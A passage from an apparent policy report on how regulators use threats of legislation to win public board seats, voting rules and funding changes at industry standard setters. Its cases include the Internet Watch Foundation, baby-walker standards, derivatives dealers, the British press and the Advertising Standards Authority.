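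The threat was also unrelated to board seats. The industry chose the new body's structure and gave at least one outsider a role. Childnet's *Review of the IWF* mentions that the director of the children's charity sat on the IWF's policy board.

In February 1999 the government published a review of the IWF and its structure, carried out by the accountants KPMG and the law firm Denton Hall. A minister told Parliament that the reviewers commended the IWF's success and recommended improvements (Hansard, 1999). A minister and the government's internet envoy attended the IWF's relaunch around the start of 2000.

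Funders still had a substantial role after that. The IWF received about £380,000 for the first nine months of 2002, mostly from internet providers. The providers sent representatives to a funding council, and four of its members sat on the IWF's board.

The IWF's *Independent Inspection Report 2019* (2019) dates the organisation's registration as a charity with an independent board to 2005. The later board had an independent chair, six trustees from outside the industry and three from within it. Outsiders therefore gained control, but nine years after the police letter. The threat of prosecution created the body quickly, but it is a poor explanation for a change to the board that came so much later. The review may have helped to bring about that change.

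### Baby walkers: a safer standard from the same standard setter

A baby walker is a wheeled frame that lets infants move around before they can walk, and it can roll down stairs. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began work on this danger in August 1994 by publishing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. It said it had reason to believe walkers presented an unreasonable risk of injury.

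Manufacturers already had a voluntary standard from ASTM, a private organisation whose committees write technical standards for many industries. After publishing the notice, the CPSC had its staff work with ASTM on new requirements to deal with falls down stairs. ASTM included them in a revised standard in early 1997, about two and a half years after the notice, and the Commission obtained the change without issuing a rule.

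Walker injuries fell by 88% between 1994 and 2008, and the CPSC said that the fall "may be attributed" to the new standard's stair requirement. Injuries could also have fallen because parents bought fewer walkers or watched their children more closely. But the requirement addressed the main danger, so it plausibly caused at least part of the drop.

The improved standard also weakened the threat of a mandatory rule. In May 2002 the Commission ended its rulemaking because it could not make the findings the law required. The law limits the Commission's power to impose a rule when manufacturers widely follow a voluntary standard that deals adequately with the risk. A separate provision requires the Commission to consider proposing an adequate existing standard as its own regulation if someone submits it during the comment period (CPSC, 2002).

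An industry can therefore remove the legal basis for a rule by fixing the problem first. That is a good outcome if the regulator only wants safer walkers. If the regulator also wants consumer representatives on the committee, it should say so at the start, because it will have little leverage once the standard is adequate.

The Commission did not use the notice to seek seats, and ASTM kept writing the voluntary standard. The next big change came in 2008, when Congress ordered the Commission to set mandatory standards for infant products. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Walkers* (2010) kept most of ASTM's text and made several requirements stricter. ASTM still wrote the private standard after the government took control of the legal rule.

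### Derivatives: committee seats for investment firms

The fourth group of firms faced their own supervisors. Banks and other dealers trade over-the-counter derivatives privately with their customers instead of on an exchange. One common type, the credit default swap, pays out if a borrower defaults. By 2005 trading had grown faster than dealers could process the paperwork, and in September they had 97,650 credit-derivative confirmations unsigned after more than 30 days.

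The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which helps supervise large banks, brought the dealers together, and they began sending supervisors joint letters with targets and deadlines. ISDA (2009), the trade association that signed one of these letters with the dealers and several investment firms, reported that the backlog had fallen to 2,479 by March 2009. Monthly trading had roughly tripled in the meantime. Paperwork suited informal pressure because supervisors could count the unsigned confirmations and see whether the dealers had kept their commitments.

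The buy side, meaning the asset managers and hedge funds that are the dealers' customers, joined the process late. The New York Fed's *Statement Regarding June 9 Meeting on Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (2008) describes that meeting, the fourth in the series, as the first to include them.

The next meeting, in April 2009, dealt directly with governance. The New York Fed's *OTC Derivatives Infrastructure Meeting* (2009) lists 15 dealers and eight buy-side firms as attending. One of the eight was Goldman Sachs Asset Management, whose parent company also attended as a dealer. The participants agreed to include both dealers and buy-side firms in the industry's decision-making and to set out their next steps in writing by 29 May.

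In a letter to the New York Fed and 11 other authorities on 2 June, they promised committees with members from both the dealers and the buy side. The committees would try to reach consensus. If they failed, a binding decision would need a super-majority, so that neither side could dominate. The letter did not specify the size of the majority or each side's share of the seats, and the detailed plans were still in draft.

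In March 2010 the firms told supervisors that they had put the new model in place, according to ISDA (2010). In a statement carried by DerivSource, the industry said that the buy side now took a larger part in setting strategy, forming policy and making decisions. The industry was describing its own reform, and a record of investors outvoting or blocking the dealers would be stronger evidence. But the investment firms did gain formal places that they had lacked at the start.

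Those places were on industry committees, and the governance promises in the June letter did not cover who sat on ISDA's own board. The new members came from large financial firms, some of which traded derivatives on a huge scale. They could speak for the dealers' customers, but savers and taxpayers had no representatives of their own.

The supervisors already had authority over many of the dealers, and after the financial crisis governments were planning much tighter regulation, so the supervisors never had to threaten a particular rule over committee seats. In the June letter the firms said they were responding to concerns from the G20, the European Commission and the US Treasury. Sharing committee seats with their customers was probably one of the smaller concessions the firms could offer. The supervisors needed mainly staff time to obtain it, though they also had to keep checking the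 firms' progress for years.

### A list to fill in for another body

A regulator can use the questions below for any standard setter, answering them separately for each thing the body or its funders need. The middle column gives answers for the IASC in 1999.

| Question | The IASC in 1999 | Another body |
|---|---|---|
| What does the body or its funders need? | US acceptance of its standards without a reconciliation | |
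| Who controls it? | The SEC | |
| Who loses if officials withhold it? | The IASC, and foreign companies that want US listings | |
| How soon can officials act? | Immediately, by leaving the existing rule alone | |
| What does it cost them? | Fewer foreign listings and a dispute with the European Commission | |
| Can the body get it elsewhere? | Only in part, because other countries can't open the US market | |
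| Would a better standard end the threat? | Possibly, because the SEC's public conditions concerned only the standards | |
| What change in membership do officials want? | A small, independent expert board with the final vote | |

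## Judging whether the threat will be believed

A threat is credible if its target expects the regulator to carry it out after a refusal. A standard setter that depends heavily on a regulator can still refuse the regulator's demands if its leaders don't find the threat credible. A simple bargaining model helps estimate how much a regulator can gain by making a threat.

### A bargaining model

Suppose a regulator asks an industry to put public members on the board of its standard setter and threatens to impose its own rules otherwise. Let C be the cost of the concession to the industry and L the cost of the imposed rules. Let p be the industry's estimate of the chance that a refusal will lead to those rules. Refusing then has an expected cost of p times L, so the industry concedes if

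C < p × L

The threat's effect depends on how likely the industry thinks the regulator is to act, not on the regulator's own estimate. An agency that fully intends to act gains nothing from the threat if the industry thinks it is bluffing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that imposed rules would cost the industry $100 million. The industry thinks there is a 60% chance that the regulator will start writing rules and a 50% chance that the rules, once written, will survive the legislature and the courts. Then p is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and the industry will give up at most $30 million to avoid the rules.

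Suppose a regulator demands a public majority on the board and a veto over appointments. The industry expects this to cost it $45 million, mostly through stricter standards, and refuses. The regulator then makes the same threat but asks for four public seats, which would cost the industry $20 million, and the industry accepts. The 1996 dispute went roughly this way. The FAF's trustees refused to let the SEC approve appointments but later accepted four more public members.

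Suppose a powerful legislator attacks the regulator before the industry has agreed to anything. The industry lowers its estimate of the chance that the rules would survive from 50% to 25%, and p falls to 15%. It would now rather risk the rules than give up four seats, although the regulator might still get two.

| Industry's estimate of p | Most it will give up | Majority and veto ($45m) | Four seats ($20m) | Two seats ($10m) |
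|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50m | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 30% | $30m | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 15% | $15m | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| 5% | $5m | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Regulators cannot measure these amounts accurately. How much a public seat would harm the industry depends on how its future holder would vote, and the industry has an incentive to exaggerate the harm. But a regulator can usually rank its possible demands by how much they would harm the industry, and consider which political events would raise or lower p.

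### Whether the regulator would act

Once the industry has refused, the threat has failed, and the regulator has to decide whether the rules are worth making for their own sake. Suppose the rules would be worth $80 million to the public if they survived, and trying to make them would cost $25 million in staff time, litigation and political trouble. The regulator should go ahead if the rules have a 50% chance of surviving, because the expected benefit is $40 million, but not if the chance is 25%, which reduces the expected benefit to $20 million.

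An industry that can make the same calculation will then stop believing there is a 60% chance that the regulator will start writing the rules. Losing political support therefore makes the rules less likely to survive and the regulator less likely to write them.

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, studied this problem for threats in general. If the threatener would be worse off carrying out the threat and can't commit to it in advance, the victim won't pay. If the threatener would be better off carrying it out, success depends on whether it could repeat the threat after the victim has paid.

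The second result matters for board seats. Suppose the industry thinks that even if it grants four seats, there is a 15% chance that the regulator will impose rules anyway. Conceding would then cost $20 million plus an expected $15 million from the possible rules. That total of $35 million is more than the $30 million expected cost of refusing. The regulator therefore has to convince the industry both that it will impose rules after a refusal and that it won't after a concession.

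Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, used ten case studies and game theory to examine how lawmakers make threats believable. Lawmakers can commit themselves beforehand, build a reputation for following through, or be visibly angry enough to act even if it would hurt them. An agency might commit itself by publishing a draft rule and a date for adopting it, so that backing down would be embarrassing. Halfteck thought that such threats often work but opposed them because they let officials change policy without the votes and court review that a law would face.

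### Evidence from pollution control and freight containers

Much of the economic research on this kind of bargain concerns pollution, where firms promise to cut emissions and the government holds off on legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, began with a single polluter and showed that some agreement always benefits both sides, and that the firm generally cuts pollution more when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement can achieve the best level of control for society, although this isn't guaranteed.

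Their result suggests that a regulator with a weak threat should ask for less rather than give up. But board seats are harder to divide than tonnes of pollution. In the example above, a regulator whose threat is worth $5 million gets nothing if the smallest useful concession costs $10 million.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, added a campaign group to the model and found that a stronger threat can also produce a smaller concession. The group must spend k to campaign for a law that would pass with probability q and force the industry to cut pollution by M, which they set at one half. The industry can keep the group from campaigning by voluntarily cutting pollution by M − k/q. Any cut costs the industry the square of its size. If the industry does nothing, its expected cost is q × M².

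With k at 0.05, these formulas give an odd pattern:

- If q is 15%, a voluntary cut of 0.17 is enough to stop the campaign. It costs 0.028, against 0.038 for doing nothing, so the industry makes the cut.
- If q is 50%, the industry would need to cut by 0.40. That costs 0.16, against 0.125 for doing nothing, so it takes its chances.
- If q is 90%, the necessary cut is 0.44, which costs 0.198 against 0.225, and the industry gives way again.

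The campaigners hold out for more as the law becomes more likely, and when its likelihood is in the middle range, their demands grow faster than the danger to the industry. A regulator that doubles its demand as soon as it gains some political support could make the same mistake.

The industry can also lobby to lower p, so a threat that looks strong can fail if the industry lobbies well. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the chance of a law as the outcome of a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters. In the invented example, suppose $5 million of lobbying would cut p from 30% to 10%. The industry's total expected cost would be $15 million, made up of $5 million for lobbying and $10 million from the possible law. That is less than the $20 million it would lose by giving up four seats.

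There is also some evidence from real industries. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) found that the threat of legislation in European environmental policy made industries willing to regulate themselves.

Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, describes a credible threat that seems to have backfired on a committee of CEN, one of the European standards organisations. Firms that combined road and rail transport dominated the committee. In 1997 it reached a preliminary agreement on two freight containers that would suit European pallets. In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the design and hinted that it might later use subsidies or compulsion to get firms to adopt it.

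Road, barge and sea operators had mostly stayed away from the committee until they feared that the standard would become mandatory. They then joined the committee or lobbied against the proposal in Brussels. The committee lost its consensus, and CEN never called a vote. The Council of the EU took the proposal off its agenda, and the Commission withdrew it in 2008.

Meyer plausibly blames the threat, but the consensus it destroyed was mainly among firms that stood to gain. A voluntary container might have failed anyway, though more quietly, if the barge and shipping companies had ignored it. The case does show that L can differ greatly between firms. The road-rail operators had little reason to fear a compulsory standard, because it would have been a victory over their competitors.

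### Free-riding

Every firm benefits if the industry avoids imposed rules, whether or not that firm contributed to the concession. Each firm therefore hopes the others will contribute instead, which economists call free-riding. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely. The simple model leaves this out because it treats the industry as one decision-maker.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution if left alone and earns $100. The government wants total emissions of 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit. Under the tax each firm would cut to 8 units and keep $64.

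If both firms voluntarily cut emissions to 8, each earns $96. But if only one takes part, it has to cut to 6 and earns $84, while the other keeps emitting 10 and earns $100. So a firm does best by free-riding if it expects the other to cut, and by cutting if it expects the other to refuse. One firm ends up making the whole cut, and the government still meets its target.

If the government raises the target to 12 units, a firm that meets it alone would earn $36, the same as it would keep under the tax. It no longer gains by acting alone, and both firms may refuse. A larger demand can therefore end an industry's cooperation even when the threatened penalty has also grown.

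Dawson and Segerson optimistically assume that firms that join will make up for any that don't. In practice, firms may leave when they see competitors paying nothing, and Dawson and Segerson quote a warning from Europe's environment agency that free-riding by small firms could endanger whole agreements.

Public seats create a similar problem. A new board's standards affect all the funders, but at least one funder has to give up a seat to make room for public members. In 1996 the AICPA and the FEI each gave up a trustee, while the FAF's other sponsors kept theirs. A regulator can reduce the problem by negotiating with an association that can decide what each funder gives up, or by threatening to penalize each firm that refuses.

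### Conditions for success

The model suggests six conditions for a threat to win public seats. The regulator or an ally needs fallback power. If neither has it, or if the law bars its use, p is close to zero. The regulator also needs the capacity to use the power. An agency with no accountants can't plausibly threaten to write accounting standards.

Political backing affects both a regulator's willingness to act and the chance that its rules survive. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) describes how governments may use voluntary agreements as weak substitutes for environmental taxes when political opposition rules the taxes out. Lyon's work suggests that an industry may even read an invitation to negotiate as a sign of weakness.

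Free-riding is easier to control when the funders are few and well organised. A modest demand keeps C below p times L for the industry as a whole and, ideally, also for the sponsors that will lose seats.

Finally, the regulator should set a deadline. Otherwise the industry can put off its answer without losing much and wait for an election or a new agency head. But a deadline is risky for a regulator that isn't ready to act, because letting it pass will make the next threat less believable.

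A regulator can make up for weak political support or a divided industry by demanding less, but even a small demand won't make up for a threat that nobody believes.

### British newspapers and their many last chances

British newspapers are a good test because politicians repeatedly threatened to regulate them by law, and several of the demands concerned public members. The early threats had some success. A royal commission proposed a voluntary press council in 1949, but the industry did not create one until 1953. In the meantime, according to *Public Inquiries and UK Press Regulation* by Street, Harker and Cross, an MP introduced a bill for such a council and withdrew it when the industry acted.

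Later demands for public members achieved less. In 1972 an official committee on privacy wanted people from outside the press to hold half the council's seats. The council added some outsiders, but industry members still outnumbered them two to one. According to Press Gazette's *From the Royal Commission to Leveson*, a royal commission repeated the demand in 1977 and asked that voluntary regulation be given "one final chance".

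In June 1990 a committee under the lawyer Sir David Calcutt recommended replacing the Press Council with a Press Complaints Commission (PCC). The PCC would have 18 months to prove itself, according to *Self-Regulation of the Press*, a chapter of the Leveson Inquiry's 2012 report. The home secretary, David Waddington, told Parliament that this was "positively the last chance" for the industry to set up an effective system without a statute. According to an article published by the London School of Economics, he added that if the industry failed, the government would have to create a statutory regime.

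The deadline and the threat produced a new body, the PCC, in about six months. Five publishers' associations set up a joint funding board, and the PCC came into existence on 1 January 1991.

Calcutt then reviewed the PCC's record and concluded in January 1993 that it had failed and that Parliament should create a statutory tribunal. His review, which Discover Leveson has published, included an appendix of draft clauses that ministers could work from. Ministers also had some support in Parliament. The Independent reported that Sir Ivan Lawrence, the Conservative chairman of the home affairs committee, backed legislation. The newspaper publishers called an emergency meeting to campaign against it, and the PCC's chairman called the proposed tribunal "a disaster for democracy".

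The government did not respond until 1995, when it decided against legislation. The PCC made some changes to its procedures, and the threat faded for well over a decade.

#### The Leveson report and the unused costs provision

In July 2011 the public learned that journalists at the *News of the World* had apparently hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a missing schoolgirl who was later found murdered. Within days the prime minister, David Cameron, announced an inquiry under the judge Sir Brian Leveson. Leveson's report of November 2012 recommended an independent regulator and a separate body to check that the regulator met set standards. In a YouGov poll, 58% of respondents supported his recommendations.

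By then the PCC already had a majority of public members, but its funders held much of the power. The industry's funding board chose the chairman at its absolute discretion, and a committee of serving editors wrote the code that the PCC applied. Membership was voluntary, and Northern & Shell, owner of the *Express* and *Star* newspapers, had left in January 2011. The PCC's former chairman told the inquiry that the *Daily Mirror* and the *Financial Times* had threatened to leave after rulings against them. Publishers that left could still benefit if the PCC prevented legislation.

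Parliament tried to deal with this in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Ponsford explains in *Media Bill passed protecting public service broadcasters and repealing Section 40* that publishers would have had to pay both sides' costs in libel and privacy cases, even if they won, unless they belonged to a regulator approved under a royal charter. Each publisher that stayed outside would have faced this penalty individually, so none could have left the cost of joining to its competitors.

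Parliament passed section 40 by an overwhelming cross-party majority, but ministers had to bring it into force, according to the press reform campaign Hacked Off (2023). They never did. Most large publishers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which did not meet Leveson's requirements. Street and colleagues call it a "marginally more robust" version of the PCC. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* set up their own complaints systems. IMPRESS was the only regulator to win approval. The *Media Act 2024* (2024) repealed section 40 with effect from 24 July 2024.

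#### What was missing

Most of the six conditions were present in 1990. Parliament could legislate, the publishers had strong associations, the demand was for another voluntary body, and Calcutt had set a deadline. Political backing was much less certain, and by 1993 it was clearly the weak point. In 2013 the law was in place, but the threat still depended on ministers who would face the newspapers' anger when they used it.

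Street and colleagues point to politicians' fear of the press. Two former prime ministers, John Major and Tony Blair, told the Leveson Inquiry that they had been afraid of antagonising it. O'Malley also argues that politicians avoided statutory reform because they feared the industry's hostility. In the model's terms, newspapers could lower p and make acting more damaging for the government, and they could do so more easily than other industries because they controlled the front pages.

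Being well organised probably helped the publishers here. Five associations could create the PCC in months, but they could just as easily campaign against a tribunal. A small, organised group of funders can deliver a deal more easily once they want one, but they are also stronger opponents if they think they can beat the threat.

Governments may also have had less intention of acting than their warnings implied. Cabinet papers cited in *‘Moving in concentric circles’?*, by Harker, Street and Cross, show that Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, told colleagues in 1946 that he did not expect the first press inquiry to lead to legislation. Harker, Street and Cross argue that later governments used inquiries to deflect blame and weaken calls for reform. This is consistent with fear of the press, since a frightened minister has good reason to prefer an inquiry to a bill.

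Some of the opposition was also principled. Guy Black, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords that section 40 would "hold a gun to the head" of the free press. As a newspaper executive, he had an interest in the outcome, but making a publisher pay its opponent's costs even when the publisher wins in court is a severe penalty, and a free press has a special claim to be independent of the state. A minister could reasonably decide that carrying out the threat would do more harm than good. The objection is weaker against regulators of accounting or product safety, so their threats may be easier to believe.

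### Legitimacy as a rival explanation

Standard setters might also accept public members without being threatened. They need courts, buyers and investors to take their rules seriously, and outsiders on the board can make the rules look less self-serving. Dawson and Segerson mention public goodwill as one reason firms cut pollution voluntarily.

Lyon and Maxwell noted that many US companies were reducing greenhouse gas emissions in 2004 even though the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits. The companies seem to have been seeking public approval, but they may also have been preparing for a later government that might impose limits. The two motives are hard to separate because legislators are also less likely to target a body that the public trusts.

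The timing of a change gives some indication of whether fear of regulation caused it. If it did, boards should change soon after a threat becomes more believable and lose interest when the threat recedes. The FAF agreed 11 weeks after Levitt's letter, which fits that pattern well. A search for legitimacy better fits the case of the Internet Watch Foundation, which got its independent board nine years after the police threat.

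Private records from before the decision would be stronger evidence, particularly if they showed whether board members were discussing a bill or complaints from users of their standards. Researchers could also compare bodies that faced a threat with similar bodies that did not in the same period. If both groups added public members at the same rate, the threat probably made little difference.

Some of the best evidence on whether the PCC believed the threat comes from its own leaders. Sir Christopher Meyer, its chairman from 2003 to 2009, suggested to the Leveson Inquiry that his tenure had been a success because he had warded off statutory regulation. The funding board's 2011 advertisement for a new chairman required a commitment to self-regulation. Both suggest that avoiding a law was still a major aim long after ministers had dropped Calcutt's tribunal.

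The repeal of section 40 removed the costs threat, which allows a further test. If IPSO's publishers now weaken the role of its independent members, they probably maintained it because they feared the law. If they keep or strengthen it over several years in which no government threatens them, legitimacy is the better explanation.

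## Deciding which seats and rights to ask for

A regulator with limited leverage should ask for terms that will change decisions. Asking for "more public members" lets the standard setter choose who they are, how their votes count and whether they have any say over appointments. The regulator should decide what it wants on these points before it writes its first letter, because the industry will resist new demands once it has agreed to a number of seats.

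### Who counts as a public member

Regulators usually look for public members among former officials, investors, consumer advocates and academics. Former officials understand regulation, but many go on to work for the firms they used to supervise. Investors want good standards, but those with time to sit on a board often come from large fund managers with commercial interests. Consumer advocates are usually independent of the industry but may know little about its technical work. Academics often know the subject well, but some take consulting fees or research money from the industry. In 1996 the SEC and the FAF could not agree on who counted as "public", and a standard setter can exploit a loose definition for years.

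FINRA's public governors may have no "material business relationship" with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organisation. According to Stoltmann and Edwards's *FINRA Governance Review*, the by-laws do not define the phrase. In 2017 two of the public governors were directors of Legg Mason and Blackstone, asset managers that owned FINRA member firms. Another was joint chief executive of Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, and would not have qualified as a public arbitrator under FINRA's own rules for investor disputes. FINRA's chairman, William Heyman, first joined the board of its predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, although he worked for the insurer Travelers throughout.

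Stoltmann and Edwards are not neutral. Both were directors of an association of lawyers who bring claims for investors against brokers, and one of the alternative governors they proposed was a lawyer who had spent his career representing investors. They also did not show that any governor had voted for the industry at the public's expense. But their objection to the definition doesn't depend on such evidence, because someone who runs a hedge fund has interests in brokerage rules that an ordinary saver does not share.

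Public members can also become less independent after they join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes a concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public representatives' changing conflicts of interest pull the board away from public priorities. An independence test at appointment will miss this, because a professor who passes it can join a broker's board a year later. The regulator should ask for yearly declarations of interests and a rule removing any member who fails the test.

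A cooling-off period keeps out people who have only just left the industry. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, a study of the US state boards that license occupations, Allensworth (2017) would treat retired professionals as outsiders if they had given up their licences for good, but not if they had suspended them while on the board. Those with suspended licences could profit later from rules that keep competitors out. The same reasoning supports a cooling-off period after a public member leaves, because someone hoping for a job at one of the funders has a reason to please that funder.

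Public members need to be competent as well as independent. Allensworth found that the public members of the Texas acupuncture board were an interior designer, a retired primary school teacher and the president of a construction company, none of whom claimed any experience of representing consumers. She recommended appointing economists or experienced consumer advocates and paying them more. Vermont, for example, paid its licensing board members $50 a day.

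A regulator could therefore ask for a definition with the following terms:

- no job, directorship, consulting contract or large shareholding in a funder, its parent company or a firm that depends on funders for sales
- the same restriction for two years before and after service
- some record of work on behalf of the people the member is supposed to represent

The second term will exclude some able people, and the regulator may have to shorten the period in a field where nearly all the experts work for a few companies.

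### How many seats, and under which voting rule

FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, part of its by-laws, allows between 16 and 25 governors and requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. An older FINRA page describes a board of 24, with 13 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. FINRA now lists 22 seats, of which 11 are public and 10 are industry. Both boards satisfy the by-law, but public governors hold a majority only on the older one. On the current board, the industry governors and the chief executive can tie a vote by voting together. A regulator that wants public control should ask for a majority of the whole board, not just more seats than the industry.

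The number of votes needed for a decision matters as much as the number of seats. Suppose a board has eight public trustees and eight industry trustees, and needs a two-thirds majority, or 11 votes, to appoint anyone. Each side then needs three votes from the other to make an appointment. Any six trustees can block a candidate, because the remaining ten are one vote short.

The table gives the position for other numbers of seats. It assumes that every trustee votes and that the public trustees vote together.

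| Public seats out of 16 | Simple majority (9 votes) | Two-thirds (11 votes) | Three-quarters (12 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Can't block | Can't block | Can block |
| 6 | Can't block | Can block | Can block |
| 8 | Can block | Can block | Can block |
| 9 | Can decide | Can block | Can block |
| 11 | Can decide | Can decide | Can block |
| 12 | Can decide | Can decide | Can decide |

A regulator that can get only six seats should care a great deal about the voting rule, because six public trustees have a veto under a two-thirds rule but no power of their own under a simple majority. The industry may agree to a two-thirds rule more readily than to extra public seats, since the rule gives its own trustees a veto too.

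A two-thirds rule also limits the damage from a badly chosen public member. If one of eight public trustees always sides with the industry, the industry has nine votes, enough to control appointments under a simple majority but two short under the two-thirds rule.

The drawback is deadlock, which may help one side more than the other. If a sitting member of the technical board stays until the trustees agree on a replacement, the side that likes that member can keep blocking replacements. The regulator should ask what happens when a vote fails, and perhaps request a deadline after which an agreed outsider makes the choice.

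Absences can remove the public trustees' power to block an appointment if the two-thirds rule counts only the members present. Suppose four of the eight public trustees on a 16-member board miss a meeting. The eight industry trustees are then two-thirds of the 12 present and can make the appointment alone.

Absences are a problem on US licensing boards. Allensworth examined the laws behind all 1,790 boards and found that 85% must have a majority of members licensed by the board itself. She then read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than 80 boards and found that professionals had even more control than the laws required. Public seats were disproportionately vacant. Connecticut had left a public seat on its board for shorthand reporters empty for five years. Outsiders held half of the seats on North Dakota's physical therapy board, but physical therapists had a majority at each of its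 last five meetings. New Jersey's court reporting board sometimes made decisions with only two members present, both of them court reporters.

Some boards also restricted what outsiders could vote on. The public member of South Carolina's dentistry board could not vote on licensing examinations, which affect how many new dentists compete with existing ones.

Allensworth recommended a law under which a meeting would have no quorum if licence holders were a majority of those present, and every member would have an equal vote on every subject. A regulator using informal leverage can't pass such a law, but it can ask the standard setter to put the same terms in its by-laws. It should also ask for a time limit on filling public seats.

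### Who nominates and who can object

Whoever draws up the list of candidates can largely determine who is chosen. Slivinski found in *Choosing the Gatekeepers* that laws in dozens of states make the governor choose a licensing board's industry members from names the profession's own association supplies, so the governor can appoint only people the association already likes. A trade group that supplied the names for public seats would have the same advantage.

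At FINRA, the existing board chooses new public governors from candidates recommended by a nominating committee. The committee must have at least as many public governors as industry ones. If the numbers are equal, one public governor who leans towards the industry can give the industry side a majority, and the people the committee recommends may later sit on it. When FINRA began in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator wanted groups such as the Consumer Federation of America and the American Association of Retired Persons to help select the public governors. Nobody elected those groups to speak for all investors either, but they don't owe their positions to FINRA's board, so they could at least interrupt the cycle of sitting governors choosing new ones.

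The regulator also has to decide what role it wants in appointments, such as a right to approve candidates. If it rejects a candidate, the standard setter can propose someone similar. An approval right also makes the regulator share the blame for a bad appointment, and the industry is likely to see the right as a takeover, as the FAF's trustees did. A separate monitoring board of public authorities can hold the right instead.

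Consultation is worth almost nothing if it means a phone call the day before an announcement. Six weeks' notice, with full disclosure of each candidate's interests and a written answer to any objection, would make it awkward for the body to ignore a serious complaint. Observer status gives the regulator no vote, but its staff can read the papers, hear the arguments and learn early when the industry is delaying a standard. A regulator with a weak threat may do well to ask for observer status first, since the industry gives up little by granting it.

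A US agency can also send its own staff to a private body's technical committees. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's policy telling agencies to prefer voluntary standards, encourages these officials to take part on an equal basis with other members and to vote where the law and their agencies allow it. But they must not dominate the body, and they should stay out of its internal management, such as choosing salaried officers.

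The Consumer Product Safety Commission used to let its staff join standard-setting committees but barred them from voting or holding leadership posts. A 2016 rule lifted the ban for employees who get advance approval from the office of the agency's executive director. A vote gives the official more influence over the standard, but it may make it harder for the agency to argue later that the standard is too weak, because the industry can point out that the agency's own employee voted for it. An official's vote also doesn't replace a public member, because the official answers to the agency, whose priorities may change after an election.

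### Which level of the body

Seats on the board of trustees that appoints a technical board affect standards slowly. Suppose the technical board has seven members who each serve one five-year term. On average, 1.4 seats fall vacant each year, so a new majority of trustees would need almost three years to choose four of the seven members. A regulator that wants a particular standard changed within a year should ask for something else, such as a seat on the committee drafting it.

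The power to set the agenda deserves separate attention, because a body can protect its funders by never starting work on a subject, which leaves the public no draft to criticise. At the FASB, a majority of the members used to set the agenda. The Accountant reported that the FAF gave that power to the chair in 2008, requiring only that the chair consult first. A public member who had joined partly to influence the agenda would have lost a vote on it while keeping the seat.

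Committees can have a similar effect. According to Allensworth, nurses did not have a majority on the Texas Board of Nursing, but they held two of the three seats on the committee that decided who got a licence and who was disciplined. So a regulator that wins a share of the seats on the main board should ask for at least the same share on any committee with power to decide. It could also ask that public members be allowed to propose agenda items, and that the body publish its reason if it rejects one.

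### Who pays

A standard setter that is funded by donations has to worry about offending its largest donors. A levy reduces that worry by collecting a small, fixed share from every firm. British advertisers have paid for their own regulator this way since the 1970s.

The industry set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962 to supervise a code for advertisements outside broadcasting. According to the ASA, John Methven, the head of the Office of Fair Trading, told an industry conference in 1974 that the system failed to tackle misleading advertisements and was too little known. The industry responded the same year by creating a separate body, the Advertising Standards Board of Finance, to collect a levy of 0.1% on display advertising. The ASA's *History of self-regulation* says the new system brought more staff to check advertisements and more effort to publicise the scheme.

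Whether the industry acted under a threat of legislation is less clear. The UK government noted in a case study that the industry had recognised from the start that failing to protect consumers might lead to a law. In 1972 the Labour Party had proposed a National Consumers' Authority, paid for by a levy on advertising. Labour was in office by the time of the conference, where its consumer minister, Shirley Williams, also spoke. But the Advertising Association's *Half a century of building more trust in advertising* says that by then the industry had fought off the idea of funding the new authority. According to the Advertising Standards Authority's *Countdown to our 50th anniversary 1974-75*, Williams and Methven said that a good code was not enough and that the public had to know how to complain. The evidence better fits official criticism, made when a law was possible, than an explicit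 threat to legislate.

The levy's main advantage is that no single advertiser can punish the ASA for a ruling by cancelling a large donation. But the Advertising Association's *The ASA is vital to the success of the advertising industry* warns that the model has changed little since 1974 and relies heavily on spending through agencies, which no longer reflects how companies advertise. A regulator asking for a levy should also ask for a regular review of who pays it.

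An article from the Council on Foreign Relations goes further, proposing that a body that tests advanced AI use only money from outside the industry to write safety specifications, while AI companies pay for shared testing tools. This would remove the industry's financial influence over the text, but someone else would have to provide the money, and a government that did so could apply pressure of its own. If the regulator can't change the source of the money, it can ask funders to commit for several years at a time, so that a firm can't cut its contribution right after an unwelcome decision.

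### Whether public members change decisions

Some of the most careful evidence comes from medicine. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen (2010) studied whether 65 US medical boards disciplined more doctors as their share of non-physician members rose. They used data from 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003, compared each board with itself over time to remove lasting differences between states, and allowed for national trends. They found no statistically significant effect on the total number of penalties or on any type of penalty.

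Other changes had clearer effects. Boards that became independent of the rest of the state government took 1.66 more actions per 1,000 doctors, about 24% above the average. Each additional full-time employee per 1,000 doctors added about 0.28 actions. A regulator might therefore gain more by asking for a larger investigative staff than for another public seat.

But no board in the study had a majority of outsiders, and on most boards outsiders held 10% to 30% of the seats, so the study can't show what happens when public members can win a vote. Law and Hansen understood that boards usually needed near unanimity to act. If so, even a small minority could have had some influence.

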